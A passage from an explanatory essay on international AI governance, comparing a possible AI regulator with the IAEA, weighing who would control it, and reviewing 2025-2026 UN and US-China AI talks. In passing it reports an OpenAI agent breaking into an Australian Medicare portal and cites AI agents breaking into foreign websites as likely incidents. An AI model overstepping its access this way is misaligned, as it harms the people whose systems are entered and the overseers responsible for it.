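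The IAEA's power also depends heavily on countries' consent. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret nuclear weapons programme while subject to the agency's inspections. The agency then sought wider powers of access, but each country could decide whether to grant them. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which underpins the inspections, and tested a nuclear weapon three years later. The IAEA can report a violation to the UN Security Council, but any of the five permanent members can veto a response.

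The treaty recognises those same five countries as nuclear powers and does not require them to accept the inspections it imposes on everyone else. A similar bargain for AI would exempt the United States and China, where most of the developers are. It might stop other countries from building dangerous models but would do nothing about accidents like the one at Hugging Face.

The IAEA mostly checks whether countries are diverting nuclear material to weapons. Its standards for preventing accidents at power stations are largely advisory, and national regulators such as the American NRC enforce their own. An international AI regulator would need stronger powers over accidents than the IAEA has.

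AI inspectors would also have less to count than nuclear inspectors do. Enriched uranium is rare and hard to make, whereas anyone who steals a model's parameters can copy them in hours. The nearest equivalent to uranium is the large set of chips needed for training, which uses enough electricity to be hard to hide. But chips have many innocent uses, and as training becomes more efficient, developers need fewer of them to match an existing model. Chip inspections would therefore work best for the newest models and gradually become less able to track older ones that were still dangerous.

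### Who would control the regulator?

Even a regulator that every country joined might be undesirable. A body that could stop any frontier model would have power over a technology that matters to armies, economies and political debate. A government with enough influence over the regulator could delay a rival's models and approve its own, or call a model unsafe because it helped dissidents. That government's opponents would have no other jurisdiction to appeal to.

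The economist Bryan Caplan made a broader version of this objection in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008). He argued that free neighbours help to undermine dictatorships, partly because people can see that others live better, and that a world government would remove the comparison. An AI inspectorate would be far from a world government, with no army and no power to tax. Still, a system that tracked every large computer could help an authoritarian government that gained control of it.

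Defenders of an international regulator can reply that power over frontier AI is already concentrated in a handful of companies and two governments. The Australians whose Medicare portal an OpenAI agent broke into have no vote on how California or Washington supervises OpenAI. An international body could give their government a say. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the present arrangement is neutral, but it shows only that a new body could spread power more widely. Whether it did would depend on its voting rules and how much the largest countries paid towards its budget.

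Even if nobody abused an international regulator, it would also reduce democratic control. American voters can replace a president who weakens safety rules, but not a foreign majority on an international board. They would have only slight influence over the regulator, because they would elect a government that appointed a delegate who helped to choose its director. No voting rule is obviously fair. One vote per country would give Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, as much influence as India. Votes weighted by population would give India and China together over a third of the total, even though Chinese citizens cannot vote out the government that would cast China's votes.

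Delegates would also answer to national governments, so each would still have most reason to count harm to their own country. The regulator would weigh harm to the whole world only if bargaining between delegates added these national interests together. Besley and Coate's model offers some hope, since in it favouritism between districts disappears when everyone shares the benefit equally. That result does not help with costs, which would fall mainly on the countries that host developers.

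Treaties usually protect members from abuse with vetoes, expiry dates and a right to leave. National parliaments can also insist on approving new powers. These safeguards make the regulator more accountable, but the right to leave brings back the free-riding that the treaty was meant to prevent, and a veto lets a careless country block action against itself. Limiting the regulator to inspection, incident reports and published findings would avoid much of this conflict. Governments would still decide whether to stop a model, knowing that others had seen the evidence. Such a body would do less to prevent harm abroad than a world regulator that could stop models itself, but it would be much less dangerous if misused, and countries would give up less by joining.

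### Where the talks stand

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel on AI and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance, with the first meetings planned for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. The panel assesses evidence and does not prescribe policy, so the UN process can help governments agree on the facts but cannot inspect laboratories or bind developers. In September 2025 an American official told the Security Council that the United States rejected centralised international control of AI.

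Some in the industry have called for global cooperation. Amodei's essay of September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, did so alongside proposals for embedded evaluators and for companies to coordinate the pace of development. Anthropic could commit itself to the evaluators, but it cannot bring about an agreement between governments.

Later that month Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to start a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' statements, which are nearly identical, though the American one uses Trump's term, "super intelligence". Bessent said in November that the two sides also expected to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

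The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. China's state news agency reported that Xi had asked for joint work to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). Trump told a press conference the next day that they would create some common safety mechanisms, but he did not describe them (TVN24's *Trump i Xi porozumieli się w sprawie AI*). An agreement about military decisions also leaves out most of what commercial laboratories do.

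EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that, on the day of the meeting, Trump told other Asia-Pacific leaders that the United States opposed global regulation that could control AI. He can consistently support warnings while opposing a regulator, because a government gives up very little by sending a warning and may prevent a crisis that neither side wants, whereas an international regulator could slow American developers. Barrett's theory predicts that governments will agree more readily to warnings than to a regulator.

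Paul Triolo, a China specialist at a consultancy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that even to exchange warnings, each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which ones to pass on. He said one likely trigger is an AI agent breaking into websites in the other country. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the September agreement might already be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow.

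Trump and Xi are due to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Until Congress passes a federal reporting law, the American side of the channel will depend on state laws, the Super Intelligence Force's instructions and what developers choose to report.
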